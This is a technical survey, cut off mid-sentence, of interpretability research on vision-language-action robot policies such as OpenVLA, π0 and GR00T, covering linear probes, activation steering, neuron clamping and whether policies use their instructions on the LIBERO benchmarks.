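# Reading goals and tasks inside vision-language-action models: probes, activation analysis and causal tests

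## How a robot policy combines images, words and actions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot. Its inputs are one or more camera images, a written instruction such as "pick up the apple" and often the robot's current joint positions, and its output is a movement. Researchers call any network that maps observations to actions a policy. They usually build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the internet, and training it further to imitate the movements in recorded demonstrations. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open-source policy with 7 billion parameters that was trained on 970,000 such demonstrations.

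Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, report success rates above 90% for VLAs after further training on a common simulated benchmark. They also describe a policy that puts the alphabet soup into a basket on command. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the policy put the soup on the floor. Watching the robot does not show whether the policy located the basket and missed, or repeated a movement towards the place where the basket stood during training. In a conventional robot, an engineer could inspect the kinematic and control models. In a VLA, there are only the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it runs, so several groups have started to study the activations. VLA designs differ in which activations can depend on the instruction and which can depend only on the image.

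### From pixels and words to tokens

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses a scene with an apple on the left of a table, a banana on the right and the instruction "pick up the apple". The scene is convenient because one can swap the two fruits, or change which fruit the instruction names, and leave everything else the same.

The policy first turns all its inputs into tokens. *π0* (2024) defines a token as "an input/output slot along the sequence dimension", meaning one position in a list, which holds one vector. In OpenVLA, two vision encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, each convert a camera image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 vectors, one for each patch. SigLIP contributes more of the meaning and DINOv2 more of the spatial detail. The model joins the two vectors for each patch end to end, and a small network called the projector converts the result to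 the same length as the language model's word vectors. A lookup table turns the words of the instruction into tokens. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) gives the resulting order as image tokens followed by instruction tokens.

Other policies encode their inputs differently. GR00T N1, NVIDIA's policy for humanoid robots, compresses each camera frame into 64 tokens, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 writes the robot's joint positions into the sequence as text. In all of these policies, information from the image and the words is still separate at this stage. The vectors for the left side of the table contain some information about the apple, but the vector for the word "apple" is the same whatever is on the table.

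### Layers, attention and the residual stream

The token vectors then pass through a transformer, which is a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to the vector already there. Leaving out some rescaling steps, with $z_{\ell,i}$ for the vector of token $i$ on entering layer $\ell$:

$$u_{\ell,i} = z_{\ell,i} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(z_\ell)_i, \qquad z_{\ell+1,i} = u_{\ell,i} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(u_{\ell,i})$$

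The running sum $z$ is the residual stream. There is one such vector for each token at each layer. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token by itself, so information can move between tokens only through attention:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(z)_i = \sum_{j \in M(i)} a_{ij}\, V z_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \underset{j \in M(i)}{\mathrm{softmax}}\left(\frac{(Qz_i)\cdot(Kz_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned matrices, and $d$ is the length of the vectors $Qz_i$ and $Kz_j$. For each token $i$, the model compares the query $Qz_i$ with the key $Kz_j$ of every token that $i$ can attend to, then takes a weighted average of those tokens' values $Vz_j$. Real models run several of these operations in parallel. The attention mask $M(i)$ is the set of tokens that $i$ can attend to. It is chosen in advance, and training does not change it.

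Language models normally use a causal mask, under which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *What's in the Image?* (2024) describes the effect in vision-language models that put the image first, where information flows from image tokens to text tokens but not back. OpenVLA uses the same order and mask, so for a given image, the vectors at its 256 image tokens are the same at every layer whether the instruction asks for the apple or the banana. The vectors at "pick up the" are also the same, since those words come before the noun. The earliest vector that could hold both "apple" and "the apple is on the left" is the one at the word "apple" after the first layer, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

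Engineers can easily change which tokens attend to which. *FoMoVLA* (2026) keeps a causal mask between the image and the instruction but puts the instruction first, so the image tokens can attend to the instruction tokens but not the reverse. A bidirectional mask lets all of these tokens attend to one another. OpenVLA's successor, OpenVLA-OFT, has the same language model, but *μVLA* (2026) notes that OpenVLA-OFT uses bidirectional attention for its input tokens, so their order no longer limits which ones can attend to which. A finding about image tokens in OpenVLA therefore may not hold in OpenVLA-OFT.

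### From tokens to a movement

OpenVLA outputs robot movements as tokens in a language model's vocabulary. Each movement has seven numbers, which give the change in the gripper's position and orientation and the state of the gripper. For each number, the developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. If sideways steps ranged from −3 to +3 centimetres, each bin would be about a quarter of a millimetre wide. The developers then replaced the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary of the language model, Llama 2, with these bins. Given "pick up the apple", the model generates seven action tokens one after another, as it would generate text, and each can depend on the image, the instruction and the previous action tokens. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes the policy as having no memory, with each step based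 only on a single image and the instruction. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which introduced OpenVLA-OFT, replaced the discrete tokens with a small network that outputs continuous numbers.

Most newer policies use a vision-language backbone to process the images and words, and a smaller network with its own weights, called the action expert, to generate the movement. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), most current backbones have 2 to 4 billion parameters. Designs differ in how the action expert accesses the backbone's activations.

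In π0.5 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the backbone and the action expert run side by side through 18 layers. The backbone's vectors have 2,048 entries and the expert's have 1,024, and the two interact only through attention. All image, instruction and joint-position tokens attend to one another, so the patches showing the apple can change with the instruction from the first layer on. The expert's action tokens attend to all of these and to each other, but no backbone token attends to an action token. At each layer the expert uses the backbone's keys and values from that same layer, so its first 13 layers cannot use anything the backbone computes only at layer 14. π0.5 can also first generate a shorter instruction, such as "pick up the plate" for "put away the dishes", and then act on that text. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) still uses the same general scheme, with the attention mask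 of π0, the predecessor of π0.5. That mask has three blocks (images and instruction, joint state, actions), and each block attends to itself and the blocks before it.

GR00T and MolmoBot instead use cross-attention, in which the action tokens supply the queries and the backbone supplies all the keys and values. In *GR00T N1* (2025), the expert alternates between cross-attention to the image and text tokens and self-attention among its own state and action tokens. It receives only the output of the backbone's 12th layer, so even its first block works with fairly processed vectors. NVIDIA found this faster and more successful than using the last layer. GR00T N1.5 passes the backbone's output through four more self-attention layers, which lets images and words mix further before they reach the expert. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) reports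 that in GR00T N1.7 the cross-attention has access to the text tokens only at every fourth layer by default.

MolmoBot learned its movements entirely from simulated data. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes an action expert with as many layers as the backbone, each cross-attending to the matching backbone layer. This design is closer to π0.5's than to GR00T N1's. As in OpenVLA, the attention mask prevents image tokens from attending to the instruction that follows them.

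| | OpenVLA | π0.5 | GR00T N1 | MolmoBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 7 discrete tokens for one step | 50 continuous steps | 16 continuous steps | 16 continuous steps, of which the robot executes 8 |
| What generates the movement | the language model itself | expert in shared attention with the backbone, layer by layer | expert with cross-attention to backbone layer 12 | expert with cross-attention to the matching backbone layer |
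| Can image tokens read the instruction? | no | yes | only if they come after it in the sequence | no |
| Where the backbone can first mix image and target noun | layer 1, at the noun | layer 1, at every image and text token | layer 1, at whichever comes later | layer 1, at the noun |

The last row gives the earliest possibility for the backbone only. Action tokens have access to both the image tokens and the word tokens, so an action expert could in principle receive "apple" and "apple on the left, banana on the right" separately and combine them within its own layers.

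A VLA therefore has no single "fused embedding", although the phrase is common. A fused embedding is any activation vector computed from both the image and the instruction, and a policy has thousands of candidates. OpenVLA's 32-layer backbone produces 8,192 vectors for the image tokens alone, and none of them is fused. In π0.5, the vectors for every image token can be fused after the first layer. Researchers who report that "the embedding" contains the goal have chosen a layer and a token position, or have averaged over many positions, and their result may depend on that choice.

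### Flow matching

OpenVLA picks its action tokens from a list. The experts in π0.5, GR00T and MolmoBot have to produce continuous numbers, and they do so by flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it step by step towards a plausible movement. In the notation of Wulff and Cangelosi, let $x_1$ be a chunk of actions from a demonstration and $x_0$ a sample of Gaussian noise of the same size. Training mixes the two in a random proportion $t$ between 0 and 1,

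$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

and asks the expert $v_\theta$ for the direction from the noise to the action, given the mixture, the value of $t$ and the backbone's activations $o$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,x_1}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,o) - (x_1-x_0)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

When the robot is running there is no $x_1$. The expert draws fresh noise and repeatedly takes a small step along its own predicted velocity, $x \leftarrow x + \delta\, v_\theta(x,t,o)$. Suppose the sideways component of the noise is 0.8 and the right movement towards the apple is −0.4. The velocity is then −1.2, and ten steps of size 0.1 lead from 0.8 to −0.4. π0.5 takes ten such steps and GR00T N1 four. (Readers who go to the originals should know that *π0* and *GR00T N1* print the training target with the opposite sign, noise minus action, which does not fit their own update rule.)

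The policy's action depends on the noise as well as on the inputs. If half the demonstrations for a situation go left and half go right, one draw of noise can send the arm left and the next can send it right. A fair comparison between two instructions therefore needs the same noise in both runs, which is why *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* holds it fixed.

In π0 and π0.5, the backbone runs once per chunk and the expert runs ten times on the stored result. Each activation in the expert therefore belongs to a denoising step as well as a layer and a token. With 50 action tokens, 18 layers and 10 steps, π0.5's expert produces 9,000 vectors for a single chunk. The robot then executes part of the chunk before the model processes new images. On robots that take 50 commands a second, *π0* used 25 actions, or half a second of movement, between image updates.

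### Reading an activation and changing it

The simplest tool for finding out what an activation carries is the linear probe. A researcher freezes the policy, runs it on many inputs, stores the vector $h$ at a chosen layer and token, and writes down next to it the quantity of interest $y$, such as the fruit in the instruction or the distance from gripper to apple. For a number, the probe is a linear regression, and for a category a linear classifier:

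$$\hat{y} = w^\top h + b \qquad\text{or}\qquad p(y=k \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)_k$$

Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ (or $W$ and $b$). Grant and colleagues, for example, fit one regression for each dimension of the action. The probe is deliberately weak, so if it can predict $y$ from vectors it was not trained on, the policy already encodes the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

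A probe's accuracy does not establish what it has detected. For example, a probe might be trained to predict the fruit named in the instruction from OpenVLA's image tokens. If every picture in the data appears equally often with each instruction, the probe cannot beat chance, because the attention mask keeps information about the instruction out of those tokens. But if all the apple requests come from a kitchen with a blue tablecloth, the probe can score 100% by detecting the tablecloth. Even a probe that does detect the instructed fruit shows only that the information is present, and the action expert may not use it.

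Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and measuring how the output changes. If a vector from the "pick up the banana" run makes the arm move right in the "pick up the apple" run, then the movement depends on something in that vector.

### The LIBERO tasks

Most of this research takes place in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study how robots learn one task after another, and supplied 50 human demonstrations for each of its 130 tasks. A task counts as solved when the simulator finds certain conditions true, such as In(A, B) for an object in a basket. Interpretability studies mostly use four suites of ten tasks each:

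- **Spatial:** the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls, and only their location tells them apart.
- **Object:** the robot picks up and places a different object in each task.
- **Goal:** all ten tasks share the same objects in the same arrangement, and only the thing to be done differs.
- **Long**, also called LIBERO-10: ten longer tasks with several stages.

The Goal suite is most similar to the example of the table with the apple and the banana. At the start of an episode, the picture is practically the same for all ten tasks, so a policy that picks the right one must have used the instruction. A few seconds later, the arm's position already reveals the task. In suites where the scene changes from task to task, a policy or a probe can in principle identify the task from the picture alone.

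The benchmark gives each task one fixed sentence. With only ten sentences to tell apart, a policy can succeed at "following an instruction" by treating each sentence as a label. In experiments with much smaller policies, Liu and colleagues found that encoding the full task description worked no better than encoding a task ID.

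## The first probes and edits, 2025

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (February 2025), Lu, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on OpenVLA because they wanted to connect it to DIARC, a cognitive architecture, meaning a control program that reasons with explicit statements such as on(bowl, plate). Such a program can detect contradictions, such as a bowl being both on the plate and in the drawer, but it needs a source for the statements. Lu and colleagues tried to extract them from OpenVLA's activations.

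### Symbolic facts in OpenVLA

They used the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, the suite in which the robot moves one of two identical bowls to a plate. They ran the policy until they had 5 successful episodes for each of the 10 tasks. At every timestep they stored 33 hidden states, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. These were the input to the first transformer layer ("layer 0") and the outputs of the 32 layers. Detector functions with access to the simulator recorded which statements were true at that timestep.

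Lu and colleagues call each statement an atom, meaning a predicate applied to particular objects. The 224 object atoms included left-of(A, B), inside(A, B) and open(A). The 12 action atoms used only the predicates grasped(A) and should-move-towards(A). At the start of an episode, should-move-towards(bowl) is true. Once the robot has grasped and lifted the bowl, should-move-towards(plate) is true instead.

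Lu and colleagues trained two probes per layer, one for the object atoms and one for the action atoms, for a total of 66. Each probe is in effect a set of linear yes/no classifiers, one per atom. They assigned whole episodes to either the training or the test set. Neighbouring frames of an episode are almost identical, so a random split of frames would have let the probes succeed by memorising training frames.

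Accuracy was above 0.90 at most layers for both object-relation and action-state atoms, and only layer 0 was clearly worse. The researchers had expected to find object relations in the early layers and action states in the later ones, where the model has had time to combine image and instruction.

Lu and colleagues say the data could have hidden a real difference between layers. Across the ten tasks, only the two bowls change position, and the robot always picks up one of them and takes it to the plate. Most relations therefore hardly vary, which makes them easy to classify from almost any layer. The researchers ask for more varied objects, layouts and goals before anyone draws a conclusion about the order.

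### What an accuracy of 0.90 is worth

The lack of variety also affects the 0.90 accuracy. Lu and colleagues removed atoms that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames, and kept the rest without balancing them. The reported accuracies are averages over all the atoms of a predicate. If a predicate has five atoms, true in 97%, 95%, 92%, 90% and 80% of frames, a "probe" that ignores the activations and always answers "true" scores 0.91. The paper does not report what constant answers would have scored, so one cannot tell how much of the 0.90 came from the activations.

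Among the atoms that do vary, many relations differ between tasks but stay fixed for most of an episode, so a probe can predict them by recognising which of the ten tasks is running. Splitting by episode does not prevent this if the same tasks occur in the training and test sets. In LIBERO-Spatial the instruction also describes the scene ("pick up the black bowl between the plate and the ramekin"), so a probe could recover some spatial relations from the sentence alone. A probe can largely predict the action atoms from the arm's pose, because every episode succeeded and went through the same stages in the same order.

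The weak result at layer 0 is the closest thing to a baseline in the study. No attention has been applied at that layer, so if the stored vector belonged to a word of the prompt, it was the same in every frame, and the probe could do no better than a constant guess. In that case, the later layers did contain more information, but it could have been about the task and the stage of the movement rather than the individual relations.

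The simplest remedy is to report the majority baseline, which is $\max(p, 1-p)$ for an atom that is true in a fraction $p$ of frames. A probe with 97% accuracy removes 40% of the baseline's errors if the baseline is 95%, and 94% of them if the baseline is 50%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and false frames, serves the same purpose, since any constant answer scores 50%.

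A second control replaces the real labels with random ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for language models. They gave every word type a random but fixed label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels mean nothing, any success should come from the probe's own capacity to memorise. They define selectivity as

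$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one argument for using linear probes.

When probing a robot model, the way labels are shuffled for the control matters. Permuting the labels of single frames destroys their usual timing within an episode, so a real probe can beat the control just by estimating how much time has passed. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies small models on synthetic sequences, instead exchanges whole label trajectories between sequences. In a robot dataset, this would preserve the fact that "grasped" usually becomes true about halfway through an episode, so the control probe could use it too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles real labels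 only among states at the same position in a sequence. For a robot, this would mean permuting the "grasped" labels among all frames from, say, step 40. A probe can beat this control only by distinguishing between episodes at the same moment. All 50 of the study's probes on language models beat its version of the control.

Control labels are an imperfect check on probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model. The score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, although the control is meant to isolate the probe's contribution. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews criticisms of baselines, metrics and the choice of classifier, along with the more basic objection that probing is correlational.

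A third remedy is to train the same probe on the policy's inputs: the output of the image encoder, the word embeddings or the joint positions. If this probe does just as well, the transformer has not made the quantity any easier to extract.

A probe that passes all these tests shows only weak decodability, meaning that it works on familiar inputs. It may still fail when someone changes the quantity it predicts and holds everything else fixed. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) measured this problem with a drawer in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*. Their probe on OpenVLA had an average error of 3.9 millimetres in ordinary runs. When they moved the drawer independently of the robot's pose, the error was 75.9 millimetres, and the prediction moved only about 15% as far as the drawer did.

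### Predicting how the scene will change

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (September 2025), Molinari, Nevali and colleagues asked whether OpenVLA's activations can be used to predict how the scene will change. They included a comparison with the inputs.

Their data were 400 LIBERO episodes, 100 from each of the four suites, with 66,931 timesteps. For every timestep $t$ they averaged the embeddings of the image patches into one vector $e_t$. The target for the probe was the difference between this vector and the one $K$ steps later:

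$$\Delta e_{t \to t+K} = e_{t+K} - e_t, \qquad K \in \{1, 3, 10, 30\}.$$

The researchers subtracted $e_t$ from the target $e_{t+1}$ because almost nothing changes in one step, so a copy of $e_t$ would have scored very well. They trained linear probes and small neural networks on OpenVLA's activations at layers 7, 15, 22 and 30, which they also averaged over positions. As a baseline, they trained the same kinds of probe on $e_t$.

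They measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that a probe accounts for. Always predicting the average change gives 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. The best probes reached these values on test data:

| Suite | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
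| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

The probes explain between a tenth and a fifth of the variation ($R^2$) one step ahead, and between half and two thirds at 30 steps. Molinari and colleagues attribute the increase to noise, which dominates over a single step but matters less as the real movement accumulates. Beyond about 100 steps, $R^2$ falls again.

The probes on activations beat the embedding baseline in all 16 combinations of suite and horizon, and most of the confidence intervals do not overlap. The paper shows the size of this gap only in a bar chart, without a table of the baseline values. The gap matters more than the scores above, which include whatever one can predict from the picture alone. The comparison somewhat favours the activations. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the winning probe received both the activations and the embedding, and the researchers picked it from several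 layers, whereas the baseline had only the embedding.

They also ran a shuffled-label test on the 123 of 128 probes that had a positive $R^2$, retraining each one on 100 random shuffles of the labels. None of the retrained probes had any predictive ability. This rules out chance, but the original probes could still be using the shortcuts through task and timing, because shuffling also breaks the labels' link to those.

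Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA "encodes an internal world model". In reinforcement learning, a world model is a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. It can be used to compare the results of different actions, such as moving the arm left or right. The probes were tested only on predicting what came next in recorded episodes, where each kind of situation tends to have one typical continuation. If the activations encode that the arm is halfway to the basket, a probe can predict the average change from there even if the activations don't represent what actions do.

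OpenVLA's attention mask makes the claim harder to defend. The paper describes the averaged positions as image patches, which in OpenVLA cannot attend to the instruction or the action tokens. If the average covered only image patches, the activations contained no information about the policy's next movement beyond what the image revealed. The advantage over the baseline would then support the smaller claim that OpenVLA's layers turn image features into a form that a linear regression can use more easily.

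The comparison between versions of OpenVLA also fits the smaller finding better. The advantage over the baseline was weaker in copies fine-tuned on LIBERO than in the general model. Molinari and colleagues take this as evidence that broad pretraining is important, but if the policy needed these predictions to act, one would expect more of them in the copies trained on the tasks. Evidence for a "world model" would require an experiment that keeps the image fixed, varies the action and checks whether the predicted change varies with it. Molinari and colleagues call their comparison with the embeddings causal, but they compared two sets of probes and changed nothing inside the policy.

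### Blending two instructions in π0

Other researchers did change activations while a policy was running, which is known as steering. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, began with a failure of π0. The policy had learned to put the cream cheese in the bowl and to put the bowl on top of the cabinet, but it failed all ten times it was told to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet.

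Li first constructed what the paper calls a text latent for each task by running π0 on 20 demonstrations of the task, recording the vectors at the instruction's tokens at every layer but the last, and averaging them over all timesteps. This gives one vector per layer and token position. Because the instruction tokens in π0 attend to the images, the average contains some information about the task's typical scene as well as the wording.

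Li tested whether a text latent was enough to specify a task by replacing every word of the instruction with a space and adding the latent to the residual stream. Each figure below comes from 100 episodes.

| Input to π0 | Object | Goal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| Spaces only | 28% | 16% | 23% |
| Spaces plus text latent | 94% | 82% | 81% |

The row where the prompt contains only spaces is a good control because it gives π0's success rate from the picture alone. Adding the text latent restores most of the success rate lost by removing the words.

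For a new task, Li combined the text latents $T_1$ and $T_2$ of two known tasks. The policy receives the new instruction as usual, and at timestep $i$ the vectors $h$ at its tokens change as follows (with the terms of Li's formula collected):

$$h \leftarrow h + (1 - 2\alpha)(T_1 - T_2), \qquad \alpha = i/\lambda.$$

At the start, $\alpha$ is 0, so the edit adds the first task and subtracts the second. Halfway through, the edit is zero. At step $\lambda$, it adds the second task and subtracts the first. For the cream cheese, the policy starts as if putting the cheese in the bowl and ends as if putting something on the cabinet. Li set $\lambda$ to the average number of policy steps in a LIBERO task, except in one task where the bottle was close to its destination and the switch had to come sooner.

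Li tested this on 20 new tasks, each of which joins a grasp from one training task to a destination from another:

| Method | Success on the 20 new tasks |
|---|---|
| New instruction, no edit | 9% |
| Gradual blend of the two instructions' word embeddings | about 42% |
| First task's instruction, then the second's from halfway | 69% |
| Blend of text latents, with the new instruction | 83% |
| Blend of text latents, with spaces for the instruction | 25% |

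The paper's main result is the rise from 9% to 83%, and the edited policy succeeded every time on the cream cheese task. But changing the written instruction halfway through, which requires no access to π0's activations, raises its success rate from 9% to 69%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from someone dividing the task into two familiar halves and choosing when to switch. Editing the activations adds another 14 percentage points. Li concludes that the policy has separate skills that it cannot combine on its own, and the prompt-switching result supports this about as well as the edit does. Prompt switching worked much less well for other policies, with success rates of 35% for π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs discrete action tokens, 2% for UniVLA and 0% for OpenVLA-OFT.

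The control with spaces is harder to interpret. A text latent could replace the instruction in familiar tasks, but a blend of two text latents succeeded only 25% of the time without the new instruction's words. Li suggests that the new instruction joins parts of the two old ones, so its words already steer the policy toward the right behavior.

Li also examined what a text latent refers to. In one test, orange juice stood where the wine bottle had been during training, and the wine bottle stood elsewhere within reach. Given the word embeddings and text latent of a wine-bottle task, π0 picked up the orange juice. Across four tasks of this type, the method succeeded in 85% of episodes. The part of the vector that might be labeled "wine bottle" seems to encode where the bottle stood during training.

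A test without any edit supports the same conclusion. In LIBERO-Object the target is always in one of two locations. Li used the prompt "pick up the cream cheese" for every target in the centre and "pick up the alphabet soup" for every target in the corner, whatever the object was. Four policies still succeeded in 86% to 99% of episodes. When Li moved the targets elsewhere, all four scored 0%. The arm went to the old location and picked up whatever was there, which Li calls spatial overfitting. This limits what the blending experiment can show about composing concepts, since a policy can solve most of the new tasks by joining two trained locations.

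### Clamping neurons that promote a word

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) presented *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* at the Conference on Robot Learning. They worked from the weights, so they didn't need recordings of a policy at work like those Li used to derive vectors.

Their method relies on the form of the feed-forward layer, the MLP in each transformer layer. Its output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

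$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i.$$

The activation $f_i(x)$ of neuron $i$ depends on the input, while its value vector $w_i$ is a fixed part of the weights. The layer multiplies each value vector by its neuron's activation and adds the sum to the residual stream. At the end of the network, the model compares the residual stream with every entry in its vocabulary to choose a token. Making the same comparison with a single $w_i$ gives a list of the tokens that the neuron promotes. In OpenVLA, for example, the lists for some neurons are almost entirely "up", "Up" and "UP".

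Häon and colleagues first asked whether such neurons remain after robot training. They drew ten value vectors at random from each layer of π0 and of PaliGemma, the vision-language model it is built on, and counted a vector as interpretable if at least 4 of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. The share of interpretable vectors was similar in both models. After robot training, tokens for robot actions appeared among the top tokens at every layer, especially the last, but they had not replaced the words.

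To steer the policy, the researchers choose a group $S$ of neurons with related words and fix their activations at a constant $\alpha$, whatever the input:

$$\tilde f_i(x) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } i \in S \\ f_i(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All other neurons work as usual. If the words on a neuron's list are still connected to movement, clamping the "slow" neurons should slow the robot down, even though nobody trained the policy to make that connection.

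Häon and colleagues tried this in simulation with OpenVLA on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Long, using groups of 10 or 20 neurons, values of $\alpha$ between 2 and 20, and ten episodes per task in each configuration. The gripper moved on average 27.73% further with "fast" neurons clamped than with "slow" ones. The effect varied widely between configurations, with standardised effect sizes from −0.09 to 1.42. Because the 27.73% figure compares "fast" with "slow", it does not show whether either group differed from the unedited policy. They also report only distances, not how often the robot still completed its task.

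They also clamped groups of "up" neurons in different parts of the network. The average displacement was 0.098 when they selected neurons from all layers, 0.086 from the later half and only 0.007 from the earlier half.

The experiments on a physical robot, a UR5 arm run by π0-FAST, had better controls. Häon and colleagues recorded 75 demonstrations of the arm putting a toy penguin into a basket, split equally among low, medium and high paths, and 120 of it putting a toy seal on a plate at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed, so any influence that words for them had on the arm's motion had to come from earlier training. After fine-tuning the model on these data, the researchers searched the neurons' token lists for keywords, picked six neurons for each of "low", "high", "slow" and "fast", and clamped them at 10. They compared each edit with no edit, with adding the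 keyword to the instruction, and with clamping six random neurons at the same value.

Editing the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and editing the "slow" neurons produced the shortest movements per step. Editing random neurons made little difference. This is the study's most informative control because it suggests that the neurons' meaning mattered, not just the disturbance from editing them, although there was only one random set. Adding the keyword to the instruction had a weaker effect than the edit. Editing the "high" and "fast" neurons, however, gave much the same results as no edit. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy's normal movement may already count as high and fast. Their results fit that explanation, but they would also fit a policy in which only some of the words still have an effect.

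The speed result is also limited because the robot never performed the task slowly. To compare all variants on identical images, the researchers computed every variant's next action at each timestep but let the arm carry out only the unedited one. The "slow" edit therefore shortened the predicted steps in situations that the normal policy had created. In the height test, the arm did carry out the edited actions, with ten runs per variant.

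*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models in Simulation*, a student project at Berkeley by Roychowdhury, Pagdanganan and colleagues, tried to reproduce the method on OpenVLA. The students clamped a group of "fast" neurons at layer 13, and the policy then succeeded in 1 of 108 LIBERO-Spatial episodes, compared with 3 of 3 without the edit. They reported that the arm overshot the plate and bumped into the bowl. This is weak evidence against the original result, because the project ran only three control episodes and tested a single layer. It does show why steering studies should report task success as well as speed.

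### A borrowed dictionary in Magma

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions* (Khan, Boskov and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025 workshop) therefore uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for a direction to edit. An SAE is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. The policy in the paper, Magma, contains the language model LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Khan and colleagues took an existing SAE for layer 25 of that language model and inserted it at the same layer of Magma.

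They collected pairs of inputs with similar scenes and instructions that differed in the target action, opening or closing the gripper. For each input the SAE encoder turns the residual vector $R$ into a list $z$ of feature activations, most of which are zero. Subtracting the "close" list from the "open" list and averaging over all pairs gives a steering vector $v$. While the policy runs, the procedure encodes the current $R$ at the final action token, adds $\alpha v$, and decodes the result:

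$$R' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}(z + \alpha v) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The next layer receives $R'$ in place of $R$. Multiplying out the formula shows that this edit has two parts. The first is the vector $\alpha W_{\mathrm{dec}} v$, which is the same at every step. The second is the difference between $R$ and the SAE's reconstruction of it, which enters the policy even if $\alpha$ is zero. This difference could be large in an SAE not adapted to robot data. A run with $\alpha = 0$ would have separated the two parts, but Khan and colleagues report only "baseline" and "steered" runs.

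In the simulated task "put carrot on plate", the gripper stayed open longer with the edit than without it. Feature 4909 was among those that differed most between "open" and "close", and amplifying it alone significantly affected the gripper. Doing so also changed the activations of many other features, more weakly but persistently, so the SAE had not isolated "open the gripper" as a unit that could be adjusted by itself. The paper does not give the number of episodes or how often the robot still delivered the carrot, which matters because a gripper that stays open too long would drop it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one behaviour with two settings, worked only in simulation, and used an SAE fitted to a language model that had never controlled a robot.

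## Whether the instruction matters once the scene is visible, late 2025 to mid-2026

The standard LIBERO test repeats the training scenes and sentences almost exactly, so a high success rate doesn't show whether a policy relied on the picture, the words or both. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues), one of two stricter versions released in October 2025, varies seven aspects of the test, including the camera position, the robot's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. Modest changes to the camera position or starting pose reduced success rates from about 95% to below 30%, but rewording the instruction reduced them only slightly. After further tests, Fei and colleagues concluded that the policies tend to ignore the instruction rather than understand paraphrases of it.

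Zhou, Xu and colleagues built *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), which moves objects and corrupts instructions to detect memorisation. Grant and colleagues report that when objects were moved, π0.5's success rates on the four suites fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. But moving an object tests whether a policy can find it, and a policy could fail at that even if it used every word of the instruction. Measuring what the words contribute requires changing or removing them while keeping the scene the same.

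### Training without instructions

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy that never received instructions with one that did. Both combine the vision-language model Qwen3-VL with an action expert like GR00T's. The comparison uses the LIBERO suites and 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark.

| Test | Trained with instructions | Trained on images only |
|---|---|---|
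| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

Except on Goal, the policy without instructions did nearly as well, because the scene shows which task to do. The ten Goal tasks share a starting picture, so the scene doesn't show which one to do. A policy that always carried out the same Goal task would succeed about 10% of the time, so 9.8% is what one would expect from guessing.

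Lian and colleagues explain this with a bound from information theory. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The conditional mutual information $I(\ell; a \mid v)$ measures how much the action reveals about the instruction to someone who has already seen the image. It has an upper limit:

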